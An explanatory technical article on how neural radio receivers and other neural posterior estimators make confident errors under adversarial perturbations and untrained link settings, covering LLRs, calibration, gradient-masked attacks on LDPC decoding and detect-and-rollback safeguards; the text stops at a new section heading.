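# Confident errors of neural receivers and other neural posterior estimators under adversarial input, and what calibration can do about them

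## What a neural receiver computes, and what calibrated confidence means

A neural receiver is a neural network that takes a received radio signal and returns, for each bit the transmitter sent, the probability that the bit is a 1. Engineers intend it to replace several hand-designed stages of signal processing in a mobile base station. It is one kind of neural posterior estimator, a network that takes observed data and returns a posterior, which is the probability of each competing hypothesis given those data.

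Any such network can make a confident error, giving high probability to a false hypothesis. Some of these errors arise by accident, when the data differ from the training examples. An attacker can also cause them by adding a small, carefully chosen disturbance to the input. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and there are many methods for improving it. How much these methods can do against an attacker depends on what the probabilities mean, which is easiest to see with a single bit.

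### From one bit to a decision

When a phone sends a file to a 5G base station, an encoder first adds redundancy with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. The encoder turns a block of information bits into a longer codeword that satisfies many parity checks, each of which requires a handful of bits to contain an even number of ones. A modulator then maps groups of coded bits to symbols, which are complex numbers that set the amplitude and phase of the radio wave. A QPSK symbol takes one of four values and carries two bits, and a 16-QAM symbol takes one of sixteen values and carries four.

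The transmitter lays the symbols out on a grid of frequencies and time steps, an arrangement called OFDM, and reserves some cells for pilots, symbols the receiver has in advance. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a ... Neural Receiver* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed in which one slot is a grid of 612 frequencies by 14 time steps. Data fill 7,956 of the cells at four coded bits each, for a total of 31,824 coded bits.

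Walls, movement and distance alter every symbol on its way. Where the phone sent $x$, the base station receives

$$y = hx + n,$$

where the channel coefficient $h$ shrinks and rotates the symbol and $n$ is noise. From $y$ the receiver computes a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each bit $b$:

$$L = \log\frac{P(b=1\mid y)}{P(b=0\mid y)}, \qquad P(b=1\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

The sign of $L$ is the decision, positive for a 1, and its size is the confidence.

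In the simplest case $h=1$, the symbol is $+1$ for a 1 and $-1$ for a 0, both equally likely, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $s^2$. The two likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-(y-1)^2/2s^2}$ and $e^{-(y+1)^2/2s^2}$, so

$$L=\frac{(y+1)^2-(y-1)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{2y}{s^2}.$$

With $s^2=0.5$, a received value of 1.15 gives an LLR of 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% probability for the more likely bit value. An LLR of 0 corresponds to 50%, 2.2 to 90% and 6.9 to 99.9%.

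The variance in that formula is the value the receiver assumes. If the true variance is 0.5 and the receiver assumes 0.25, every LLR is twice as large as it should be. The bit decisions don't change, because the LLRs keep their signs, but a bit with a stated probability of 99% is right only about 91% of the time.

LLR sign conventions differ between papers, which makes it easy to misread results when comparing them. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) treats a positive LLR as a 1, as above. *DeepRx* (Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen, 2020) defines a conventional receiver's LLR with bit 0 in the numerator, but its training loss treats a positive network output as a 1. Chen and colleagues trained their network with positive for 1, then reversed the sign when they exported it to NVIDIA's base-station software.

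The LLRs go to the LDPC decoder, where their size affects whether a wrong bit gets corrected. Suppose a parity check covers three bits whose true values are 1, 0 and 1, and the first two arrive with LLRs of $+4$ and $-4$, so that each is right with probability 98.2%. The check requires the third bit to be 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. They differ with probability $0.982^2+0.018^2\approx 0.965$, which corresponds to an LLR of about 3.3 for the third bit. The decoder adds this to the third bit's own LLR. If the receiver had wrongly given that bit an LLR of $-1$, the sum would be $+2.3$ and the decoder would correct the error. If it had given the bit an LLR of $-8$, the sum would be $-4.7$, and the error would remain and feed into every other check that contains the bit. A real decoder repeats these updates over the whole codeword, ten times in the simulations of Saini and colleagues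 and up to twenty in those of Chen and colleagues. The block error rate (BLER) is the share of blocks that are still wrong after decoding.

### What the network learns jointly

A conventional receiver reaches its LLRs in separate steps. As Honkala and colleagues set them out, it first divides the known pilots out of the received signal, which gives raw estimates of the channel at the pilot cells. It interpolates these to the rest of the grid and estimates the noise power. An equaliser, usually the linear minimum mean-square error (LMMSE) type, uses both to undo the channel and produce an estimate $\hat x$ of each symbol. Finally a soft demapper compares $\hat x$ with the nearest permitted symbols on either side of the question. In the sign convention used here,

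$$L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\min_{x:\,b=0}|\hat x-x|^2-\min_{x:\,b=1}|\hat x-x|^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the power of the complex noise, twice the variance per real dimension. The formula is a good approximation if the equaliser has removed every trace of the channel and only white Gaussian noise remains.

DeepRx, which Honkala and colleagues built at Nokia Bell Labs, computes the LLRs from the grid in one pass. Its input stacks the received signal, the pilots in their positions and the raw channel estimates at those positions. Eleven blocks of convolutions, which combine neighbouring cells in time and frequency, turn this input into one LLR per bit. The NeuralReceiver included with Sionna, an open-source simulator of radio links, is also a deep stack of convolutions. It has about 4.86 million trainable parameters and, according to Saini and colleagues, estimates the channel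 only implicitly.

Both kinds of network learn from examples in which the transmitted bits are available. For a bit $b$ to which the network gives probability $p$ of being 1, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\,b\log p-(1-b)\log(1-p).$$

A correct decision at 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, and a wrong one has a loss of 4.6. If the bit is a 1 in a fraction $r$ of the training examples with the same received signal, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs $p=r$. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would therefore output the exact posterior for the process that generated its training examples. With little data, the outcome is often worse. *Uncertainty-Aware and Reliable Neural MIMO Receivers via Modular Bayesian Deep Learning* (Raviv, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes conventionally trained receiver networks as typically overconfident.

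In simulation, DeepRx's joint approach gained roughly 2 dB (a factor of about 1.6 in power) over a practical LMMSE receiver with two pilot symbols per slot, and matched an LMMSE receiver that had perfect channel information. When Honkala and colleagues added interference from a neighbouring cell, DeepRx beat that idealised receiver by 2 dB after decoding. They think the interference probably violated the Gaussian assumption in the LMMSE receiver's demapper and made its LLRs inaccurate, whereas DeepRx had seen similar interference in training. They also say that a conventional receiver with interference rejection could probably narrow the gap.

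### How close neural receivers are to deployment

By late 2026 several groups were no longer relying only on simulated channels. For *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements* (2026), Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues recorded transmissions from commercial phones in a laboratory, on an office floor and on a drone, then ran neural receivers on the recordings offline. A network trained only on simulated channels made less than half as many block errors after further training on recordings from a real site. On a data-centre-class NVIDIA chip, inference took 2.2 milliseconds for the full network and 0.7 milliseconds for a shallower version.

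Chen and colleagues tested neural receivers in a working 5G uplink in a corridor. At one position around a corner, a neural receiver trained on a ray-traced model of that corridor reached 16.2 Mb/s, compared with 4.1 Mb/s for a conventional receiver. A neural receiver trained on the industry's standard channel models reached only 2.4 Mb/s there, and it also performed worse than the conventional receiver with a direct line of sight. The test covered only five positions in one corridor, but it suggests that the training channels can matter more than the choice between a neural and a conventional receiver.

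*Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers* (Luostari, Korpi and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect in a broader campaign, with measurements from eight sites. It tested a DeepRx variant at the industrial site least like the others. To reach a bit error rate of 1% before decoding, the network trained on simulation alone needed 2.3 dB less signal quality than a conventional receiver. After it had also learned from measurements, including some from that site, it needed 2.9 dB less. The conventional receiver was deliberately basic, so the absolute gains somewhat overstate the network's advantage.

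Commercial products lag behind these experiments. In July 2026 Nokia announced a radio platform that runs on NVIDIA processors, with pilots due by the end of the year and general availability in 2027 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Nokia’s new AI-RAN platform and Standalone AI-RAN node with Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). In November, *Nokia restates AI-RAN target* (Tomás, 2026) reported that the company's current gain in spectral efficiency, the data carried per unit of spectrum, was a little above 20%, against a target of 100% for 2028. These figures cover the whole platform. In October Nokia listed its signal-processing functions as channel estimation, beamforming, user pairing and scheduling, which are separate steps rather than a complete neural receiver (RF Globalnet, *Nokia Advances AI-RAN Toward Commercial Deployment And Physical AI*).

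The operator Orange is testing complete neural receivers in proof-of-concept trials (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check*). Ericsson and T-Mobile already run a neural network in large trials on live traffic, but it predicts radio conditions for scheduling and does not detect bits (RF Globalnet, *T-Mobile 5G Advanced Network Achieves World First With Ericsson AI RAN Innovation*, 2026).

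### Two posteriors, and how to approximate them

The word "posterior" has two uses in this literature. One is the posterior over the message, $p(b\mid y)$, or more generally over hidden parameters $\theta$ such as the physical constants behind a measurement. The other is the posterior over the network's weights $w$ given its training data $D$. Raviv and colleagues work with the weight posterior: they treat the weights as random variables, draw several sets of them, and average the resulting outputs. The average approximates

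$$p(b\mid y,D)=\int p(b\mid y,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw .$$

The spread of $p(w\mid D)$ reflects a shortage of training data, while the spread of $p(b\mid y)$ reflects noise in the signal and would remain even with unlimited training data. Here, "posterior" on its own means the posterior over messages or hidden parameters.

Exact posteriors are usually too expensive to compute, so one needs a way to say how far an approximation is from the truth. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

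$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right],$$

which is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its two directions differ. If the correct probability for a bit is 90% and the receiver outputs 99%, the divergence from the correct distribution $p$ to the output $q$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is 0.14, and in the opposite direction it is 0.07.

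Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, say Gaussians, and searches it for the member $q$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y))$. Since the exact posterior is out of reach, the search maximises a substitute, the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y,\theta)-\log q(\theta)\big]=\log p(y)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y)\big).$$

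The term $\log p(y)$ does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Ordinary variational inference repeats the search for every new observation. Amortised inference pays once. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, describe the bargain: a long training phase over many simulated or historical problems, after which the network produces an approximate posterior for a new data set at negligible cost. One can train such a network on the variational objective. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) instead draws parameters $\theta_i$ from the prior, simulates data $y_i$ from each, and fits a network $q_w$ to the pairs by minimising

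$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_w(\theta_i\mid y_i).$$

For large $N$ this equals, up to a constant, the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p(\theta\mid y)\,\|\,q_w(\theta\mid y))$ over simulated data. NPE therefore minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction to variational inference.

Training a neural receiver on simulated transmissions is neural posterior estimation (NPE) with the transmitted bits as the parameters. The simulator sends random bits through a random channel and adds random noise. The cross-entropy loss, summed over the bits, is the NPE loss for a network that outputs a separate probability for each bit and leaves the dependence between bits to the decoder.

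The NPE loss is an average over the training distribution, so a low loss does not bound the error at any single $y$. Shreshtth and colleagues add that accuracy and stability degrade when the data come from a different process than the one used in training. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the assumed model does not contain the process that produced the data. An attacker causes misspecification if the training simulator did not include one.

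### The attacker's budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the input, limited in size, that someone chooses to make the output as wrong as possible. Saini and colleagues add it at the receiver's antennas, so that $y=hx+n+\delta$, and write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is some measure of the receiver's error and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. They fix the budget through the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the perturbation relative to the signal in decibels. With average signal power 1 in each of $N$ received values, $\varepsilon^2=N\cdot10^{\mathrm{PSR}/10}$. A PSR of $-20$ dB allows the attacker 1% of the signal's power. On their grid of 2 antennas, 14 time steps and 128 frequencies, 3,584 values in all, that makes $\varepsilon$ about 6, or a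 typical change of 0.1 to values of typical size 1.

Projected gradient descent, the usual way to search for $\delta$, starts from a random perturbation and repeatedly moves it a fixed distance in the direction that raises $\mathcal{L}$ fastest. If a step makes the perturbation longer than the budget $\varepsilon$, the method scales it back to length $\varepsilon$. The natural control is Gaussian noise of the same power, since any strong enough jammer can disrupt a link.

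In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the network's weights. In Saini and colleagues' version, the attacker also knows the exact channel at that moment. In their transfer attack, the attacker designs a perturbation on one set of channels and applies it to others, which is closer to what a real jammer could do. Elsewhere in machine learning, "transfer attack" more often means a perturbation designed against one network and used on another. Saini and colleagues leave out the radio path between jammer and base station, so they present their results as a weakness of the receiver model, not as a demonstrated attack over the air.

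### Calibration and coverage

A network is perfectly calibrated if, among all cases where it gives its chosen answer probability $\pi$, that answer is right in a fraction $\pi$ of them. Raviv and colleagues write this for a transmitted symbol $s$ and an estimate $\hat s$ as

$$P\big(s=\hat s \,\big|\, P_w(\hat s\mid y)=\pi\big)=\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in[0,1].$$

They add that the network's outputs then coincide with the true conditional distribution, but this claim is too strong. If ones and zeros were equally common, a receiver that ignored the received signal and assigned every bit a 50% probability of being one would satisfy the condition, yet be useless. Many cruder summaries of the exact posterior are calibrated, as is the exact posterior itself.

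Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the condition into a number. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here is an invented receiver that is accurate but overconfident, tested on 10,000 bits.

| Stated confidence | Bits | Errors implied | Errors observed | Observed accuracy |
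|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9,000 | 9 | 180 | 98% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% |

The receiver gets 96.2% of the bits right. Its ECE is only $0.9\times0.019+0.1\times0.10\approx0.027$, but errors at 99.9% confidence are twenty times as common as they should be, and the decoder receives an LLR of 6.9 where 3.9 would be right. A receiver can therefore have a small ECE and still make far too many confident errors, which are the ones a decoder handles worst. Shrinking the LLRs would help without changing any decisions, and most recalibration methods are based on this idea.

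For continuous parameters, the equivalent is coverage, the frequency with which a stated region contains the true value. If an NPE network gives a 90% interval for each of 1,000 fresh simulations, about 900 intervals should contain the parameter that generated the data, and a count of 820 would show that the intervals are too narrow. Coverage also applies to sets of discrete hypotheses, such as a shortlist of 16-QAM symbols, but it has to be judged together with the size of the set, because a list of all 16 symbols always contains the right one.

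Each of these quantities is a frequency over some population of inputs, so the same network can be calibrated on one population and badly miscalibrated on another. Suppose a receiver assigns 90% confidence to a large group of bits, half from phones in plain view and half from phones behind a corner. If it is right 99% of the time on the first half and 81% on the second, the pooled accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero, though 90% is wrong for both groups. Changes of configuration have a similar effect. Elnashar (2026), in *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, found that a public DeepRx model made confidently wrong decisions under a pilot layout that the 5G standard permits but the training data lacked.

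An attacker deliberately changes the population of signals that reach the receiver. If a perfectly calibrated receiver assigns 99% confidence to a million bits, about 10,000 of them are wrong, and calibration does not restrict which signals produce those errors. The attacker can also cause errors that would not have occurred otherwise, because a perturbation can produce signals so rare under ordinary noise that they hardly affect any average over clean data. Engineers can measure calibration on attacked signals, but the score holds only for that attack at that power, and the attacker can change both.

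## How neural receivers fail under attack and outside their training conditions

Two studies from 2026 measured how neural receivers perform on input that doesn't resemble their training examples. Saini and colleagues added optimised perturbations to the received signal, while Elnashar changed only ordinary settings of the radio link, such as the phone's speed or the pilot layout. In both studies, a receiver that normally works well lost nearly every block under some conditions.

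### Why the obvious attack fails

Saini and colleagues attacked the Sionna NeuralReceiver and a reduced DeepRx with about 0.64 million parameters. Their simulated link used QPSK and an LDPC code that turns 1,392 information bits into 2,784 coded bits. The signal was strong enough that block errors were rare without an attacker.

Maximising the error in the final output is the obvious way to attack such a link, but it did not raise the BLER above its level without an attack at any PSR up to −8 dB. The attacker takes the cross-entropy loss on the decoded bits and works backwards through ten decoder iterations and then the network to find the gradient, the direction in which to change each received value. Taking 100 steps of projected gradient descent on this loss did no better than taking one, and neither did noticeably better than Gaussian noise of the same power, which also did not raise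 the BLER in that range.

Saini and colleagues attribute this apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which the receiver has weaknesses but the gradient is too small to lead the attacker to them. The same problem occurs in image recognition, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial perturbations and found that seven relied on this effect, which an attacker can get around.

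In the LDPC decoder, the masking arises in the parity checks. When a check combines two incoming LLRs of sizes $a$ and $b$, the message it produces has size

$$2\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh(a/2)\,\tanh(b/2)\big).$$

Tanh flattens out near 1 for large inputs. If $a=10$ and $b=4$, the message has magnitude just under 4, and a small change in $a$ changes it by only about 1/400 as much. Most LLRs are large when the signal is strong, and the gradient shrinks further with each decoder iteration. For the NeuralReceiver, Saini and colleagues measured a gradient of about $10^{-3}$ after one iteration and $10^{-7}$ after five. For DeepRx, it was about $10^{-9}$ after four.

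The cross-entropy loss probably contributes too. For a correct bit with an LLR of size $L$, its gradient is $1/(1+e^{L})$, or about $10^{-7}$ at $L=16$, and LLRs usually grow as decoding succeeds. The measurements do not separate this effect from saturation in the checks. Either way, the attacker can avoid the problem by measuring the attack's effect earlier in the chain.

### An attack on the LLRs

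Saini and colleagues tried two losses that do this. One adds up the cross-entropy after every decoder iteration, so that the early iterations, where the gradient is still large, dominate. The other leaves out the decoder and uses only the LLRs that the network passes to it. With $s_j=+1$ if the $j$-th coded bit is a 1 and $s_j=-1$ if it is a 0, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LLR}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\{0,\;2-s_jL_j\}.$$

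The product $s_jL_j$ is positive if the receiver has the bit right and negative if it has it wrong. A correct bit adds nothing to the sum if its LLR has size 8, and adds 1 if its LLR has size 1. A wrong bit adds 3 if its LLR has size 1, and 10 if its LLR has size 8.

The attacker maximises this loss, and moving a wrong bit from −7 to −8 raises it as much as flipping a bit from +0.5 to −0.5. The loss has no upper limit, so the attacker can keep raising it by making wrong bits more confident. If the loss only counted wrong bits, the attacker would have no reason to push a bit further past zero, and many wrong bits would have small LLRs and be easy for the decoder to correct. Correct bits with an LLR above 2, or 88% confidence, have no gradient under this loss, so the search concentrates on bits that are doubtful or already wrong.

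Both losses worked. On the channels for which the attacker had designed the perturbation, they drove the BLER to about 1 at every power tested. On new channels their results differed widely at low power:

| Receiver | Where the loss measures the damage | BLER at −12 dB | BLER at −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | After each decoder iteration | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
| NeuralReceiver | Before the decoder | 0.23 | 0.76 |
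| DeepRx | After each decoder iteration | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | Before the decoder | 0.030 | 0.72 |

The attack on the LLRs raised the NeuralReceiver's BLER to about 0.5 on new channels at a PSR of −10 dB, meaning the perturbation had a tenth of the signal's power. The attack on the decoder iterations needed −5 dB to reach the same BLER, and Gaussian noise needed −1.5 dB, about 70% of the signal's power. Against DeepRx, all three needed 1 to 3 dB more.

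Saini and colleagues attribute the better transfer to where the perturbation falls. The attack on the LLRs concentrates its power on the time steps that contain the pilots, although the attacker had no information about the grid layout. The pilots stay in the same place on every channel, so a perturbation concentrated on them also works on channels the attacker has never encountered.

The experiment favours the attacker in several ways. Even in the transfer test, the attacker has all the network's weights and is perfectly synchronised with the phone, and no radio path distorts the perturbation on its way to the antennas. Saini and colleagues did not attack a conventional receiver, so their results do not show whether one would perform better. Corrupted pilots would also spoil a conventional receiver's channel estimate.

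### What a confident error does inside the decoder

A wrong bit with a large LLR is hard to correct and can spread its error to other bits. Suppose a bit whose true value is 1 belongs to three parity checks, and each check correctly sends it a message of +3. The bit replies to each check with its own LLR plus the messages from the other two checks. The decoder leaves out the check's own message to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

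If the receiver gave this bit an LLR of −1, each check receives $-1+3+3=+5$, and the error disappears after one iteration. If the receiver gave it −8, each check receives −2, which still has the wrong sign. The check then pushes its other bits toward the wrong values. For example, if a check has four bits and two of the others arrive correctly with LLRs of size 4, the last one receives a message of size 1.8 in the wrong direction.

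Two confident errors in the same check do more harm because they cancel, so the check appears satisfied. Each wrong bit then receives a message that supports its wrong value, and the message is stronger if the other wrong bit has a large LLR.

Overconfidence spread evenly over all bits is much less harmful. In *Improved Quantum LDPC Decoding Strategies for the Misidentified Quantum Depolarization Channel*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2012) simulated a classical LDPC code of 2,040 bits in which noise flips each bit with a fixed probability, and varied the probability that the decoder assumed. Assuming too little noise makes every LLR too large, and it raised the BLER more than a moderate overestimate did. But they also cite an earlier finding by MacKay and colleagues that the BLER is not very sensitive to the assumed noise level.

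The errors an attacker aims for are closer to those caused by impulsive noise, which comes in short, strong bursts. In the earlier example, a symbol is sent as +1 to a receiver that assumes Gaussian noise with variance 0.5. The LLR is $4y$, where $y$ is the received value, so a burst that pushes $y$ to −5 produces an LLR of −20. Chuah (2005), in *Decoding of low-density parity-check codes in non-Gaussian channels*, found that such noise makes errors spread through decoders designed for Gaussian noise. Some of these errors cannot be corrected, and others go undetected.

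A simple protection is to cap the size of the LLRs. In the example with three checks, a cap of 3 would turn the −8 into −3, and each check would receive +3 instead of −2. A cap also discards justified confidence, so whether it helps depends on the decoder. In *The Benefit of Thresholding in LP Decoding of LDPC Codes*, Feldman, Koetter and Vontobel point out that changing the LLRs cannot improve an optimal decoder. They prove that capping helps a suboptimal linear-programming decoder for certain codes when the signal is strong enough.

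Some learned receivers already cap their LLRs. The receiver in *Learning Successive Interference Cancellation for Low-Complexity Soft-Output MIMO Detection* (2026) searches only some of the possible messages. If the search finds no candidate with the opposite value for a bit, the receiver uses a rougher estimate of that bit's LLR, divides it by five and caps it at a tenth of the usual maximum.

### A silent failure without an attacker

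Elnashar compared a public 1.23-million-parameter DeepRx model from MathWorks with a conventional MMSE receiver. He started from a baseline and changed one setting at a time, testing 16 settings in all. For each, he simulated 200 slots at each of 11 signal-to-noise ratios and estimated the ratio at which 10% of blocks fail, with a standard error of about 0.3 dB. The neural receiver was better by 0.9 to 2.0 dB in three settings and tied in ten. The table shows the baseline, two of the three settings where the neural receiver was better, and the three remaining settings.

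| Setting | Conventional receiver | Neural receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (16-QAM, two pilot symbols per slot) | 6.4 dB | 6.4 dB |
| Echoes close together (30 ns delay spread) | 14.2 dB | 12.3 dB |
| Doppler shift of 200 Hz | 12.5 dB | 11.6 dB |
| Doppler shift of 500 Hz | Not reached | 12.4 dB |
| QPSK | 0.4 dB | 2.3 dB |
| Three pilot symbols per slot | 6.4 dB | Not reached |

Doppler shift is the change in frequency caused by motion, and at this carrier frequency a shift of 500 Hz corresponds to roughly 150 km/h. Elnashar writes in his conclusion that the neural receiver also fails at 500 Hz, but in his results it works there.

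The most serious failure occurred when slots had three pilot symbols. The 5G standard permits this, but the training data contained only slots with one or two. The neural receiver got every block wrong at all signal-to-noise ratios from 4 to 18 dB, while the conventional receiver made no block errors at 8 dB. An operator could not have detected the failure from the network's output alone, because it had the right shape, contained no invalid numbers, and had LLRs of the usual sizes.

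Elnashar calls this a silent failure, as opposed to a hard failure that stops the software. With 64-QAM, for example, the software fails immediately because each symbol carries six bits but the network has only four outputs per cell. The silent failure came from a change in the pilots, and the attack by Saini and colleagues also concentrated on the pilots. These networks may therefore depend heavily on a familiar pilot pattern, though neither study tested this directly.

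### Why a small correction cannot repair these errors

One possible remedy is a second network that adjusts the LLRs. An engineer might limit the size of each adjustment to $\Delta$ so that the second network cannot do much damage. Elnashar proves that such a correction cannot repair a confidently wrong bit, defined as one whose LLR has the wrong sign and a magnitude greater than $\Delta$.

The proof takes two lines. Suppose the wrong LLR is positive, so that $L>\Delta$. The correction $r$ is at least $-\Delta$, so $L+r>0$ and the decision remains wrong. The same argument holds with the signs reversed. If a fraction $p_{\mathrm{cw}}$ of the bits are confidently wrong, then for every correction $r$ within the limit,

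$$\mathrm{BER}(L+r)\ \ge\ p_{\mathrm{cw}},$$

where BER is the bit error rate before decoding.

Elnashar measured this fraction with $\Delta=\ln 4\approx1.39$. Under conditions like those in training, it fell as the signal improved. With three pilot symbols it levelled off at about 7%, so no correction within $\Delta$ could have brought the bit error rate below that level.

The threshold for "confident" is low, since an LLR of $\ln 4$ means odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. The 7% therefore includes every wrong bit above 80%, and Elnashar does not report how many were above 99%. The floor also depends on the chosen limit $\Delta$, because more of the wrong bits would fall within a larger limit.

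The result also covers only bit errors before decoding. A correction that moves a wrong LLR from −2 to −0.7 leaves the bit wrong but makes it easier for the parity checks to overturn. The proof therefore does not rule out that a bounded correction could let the decoder recover whole blocks. Still, a 7% bit error rate is high for this code, which sends only about 1.6 coded bits per information bit. Without LLRs, even an ideal code at this code rate could correct randomly placed errors in only about 7% of the coded bits.

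### Choosing between two receivers

Elnashar proposes detect-and-rollback, which runs the neural and conventional receivers side by side. For each slot, a detector compares their LLRs and passes one complete set to the decoder. He tested two detectors.

The disagreement detector selects the conventional receiver when the two receivers make different decisions on more than 5% of the bits. This worked with three pilot symbols. The detector switched away from the neural receiver on 94.7% of slots, averaged over all signal-to-noise ratios, and the link reached a 10% BLER at 6.4 dB, the same as the conventional receiver alone.

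This detector made things worse at a Doppler shift of 500 Hz, where the conventional receiver failed and the neural one was right, because a high rate of disagreement does not show which receiver is wrong. Even at 18 dB, the detector selected the conventional receiver on 18% of slots. About 95% of those blocks failed, which alone kept the BLER above 10%.

The confidence detector uses only the bits on which the receivers disagree. It divides the size of each LLR by the median size for the same receiver, because the two receivers produce LLRs on different scales. If the neural receiver has the larger normalised LLR on more than half of these bits, the detector selects it. At 500 Hz, the failing conventional receiver had relatively small LLRs on those bits, and the detector came within 0.06 dB of the neural receiver's performance. With three pilot symbols, the detector wrongly selected the neural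 receiver on some slots because that receiver's wrong bits had large LLRs.

Adjusting the disagreement detector's threshold did not solve the problem. Thresholds of 1% and 5% protected the link with three pilot symbols but failed at 500 Hz, while thresholds of 20% and 50% protected it at 500 Hz but failed with three pilot symbols. At 10%, the link did not fully recover in either setting. Combining the detectors did not help either. Accepting the neural receiver when either detector approved it performed about the same as using the confidence detector alone, and Elnashar argues that requiring both to approve amounts to using the disagreement detector alone.

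A better signal is available after decoding, when the checksum in each 5G block shows with high reliability whether the block is correct. A base station could decode both sets of LLRs and keep the result that passes, but in the worst case this doubles the decoding work. Elnashar left that option for later and emphasised the low overhead of his own detectors, which he says add less than 5% to the delay. His measurements support this on a desktop processor, where the delay per slot rose from 81 to 85 milliseconds. On a graphics processor it rose from 33 to 46 milliseconds, mainly because of the conventional receiver, which the 5% figure excludes.

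Elnashar tested neither detector against an attacker. The confidence detector looks especially vulnerable because the loss that Saini and colleagues used raises the LLRs of wrong bits, and the detector's decision depends on those LLRs. To defeat the disagreement detector, an attacker would have to make both receivers reach the same wrong decisions, or disable the conventional receiver so that switching to it does not help.

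### Attacks on learned decoders and whole links

Researchers had attacked other learned parts of a radio link before these studies. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, targeted wireless autoencoders, in which the transmitter and receiver are neural networks trained together. Their perturbations raised the block error rate (BLER) by orders of magnitude and did more damage than ordinary jamming. Classical codes were more robust to both the perturbations and jamming.

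Later attacks on autoencoders drop some of the assumptions that favour the attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to generate perturbations that do not depend on the transmitted signal (*GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on ... Autoencoder-based Communication System*, 2025). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues simulated the radio channel between attacker and receiver (*Intelligent Disruption*, 2026), which Saini and colleagues left out. Ho, Lang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient (*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, 2026). For cases where the attacker does not know the receiver's details, they designed the perturbation on several substitute models.

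Learned decoders are also vulnerable. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) attacked two transformer-based decoders. For one short LDPC code, the share of wrongly decoded codewords rose from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 26. For a longer code, they designed perturbations against one learned decoder and applied them to the other, whose error rate rose from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 55. The same perturbations raised a conventional decoder's error rate only from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 10,000.

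The size of these perturbations is uncertain because the formula in Lei and colleagues limits their length to a thousandth of the signal's, or a millionth of its energy, while the text puts the limit at a thousandth of the energy. Random noise at the same limit also raised the learned decoders' error rates by up to five times, which is surprising on either reading because noise that weak barely adds to the noise already present.

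That comparison also doesn't establish that conventional systems are safer, because its conventional decoders faced only perturbations designed for a neural network. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed specifically for LDPC codes, which uses weak spots in the pattern of parity checks, and compares a conventional link with a learned one that maps images directly to radio symbols. The attacker needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power to cause the same distortion in the learned link. The paper attributes this to training with channel noise, which makes the learned decoder respond smoothly to changes in its input. The learned link reconstructs images and outputs no bit probabilities, so the result may not carry over to a neural receiver, but it shows how much such comparisons depend on which system the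 attack was designed for.

### Calibration under attack

Saini and colleagues report block errors and gradient sizes, and papers on attacks against decoders and autoencoders report error rates or the share of attacks that succeed. Elnashar's count of confidently wrong bits comes closest to a measure of calibration, but it uses a single threshold and involves no attacker.

Some work on learned receivers reports calibration on clean signals. *Geometric Inductive Biases for Semi-Supervised Equalization* (2026) feeds a learned equaliser's LLRs to a 5G LDPC decoder and reports an ECE of 0.012 for the equaliser, compared with 0.089 for a standard transformer. On one simulated channel, the equaliser also reached a BLER of 1% with 2.5 dB less signal power than the transformer. The two networks differ in more than calibration, so the gain may have other causes.

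None of these studies measured calibration under an optimised attack, and no such measurement appears to have been published for any neural receiver. It would be easy to make, because the attack by Saini and colleagues already uses the LLR and true value of every coded bit, which is all that an ECE calculation needs. For now, the evidence that their attack produces confident errors is indirect. The loss increases with the confidence of wrong bits, and the decoder fails.

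## Exact Bayesian inference with the attacker left out of the model

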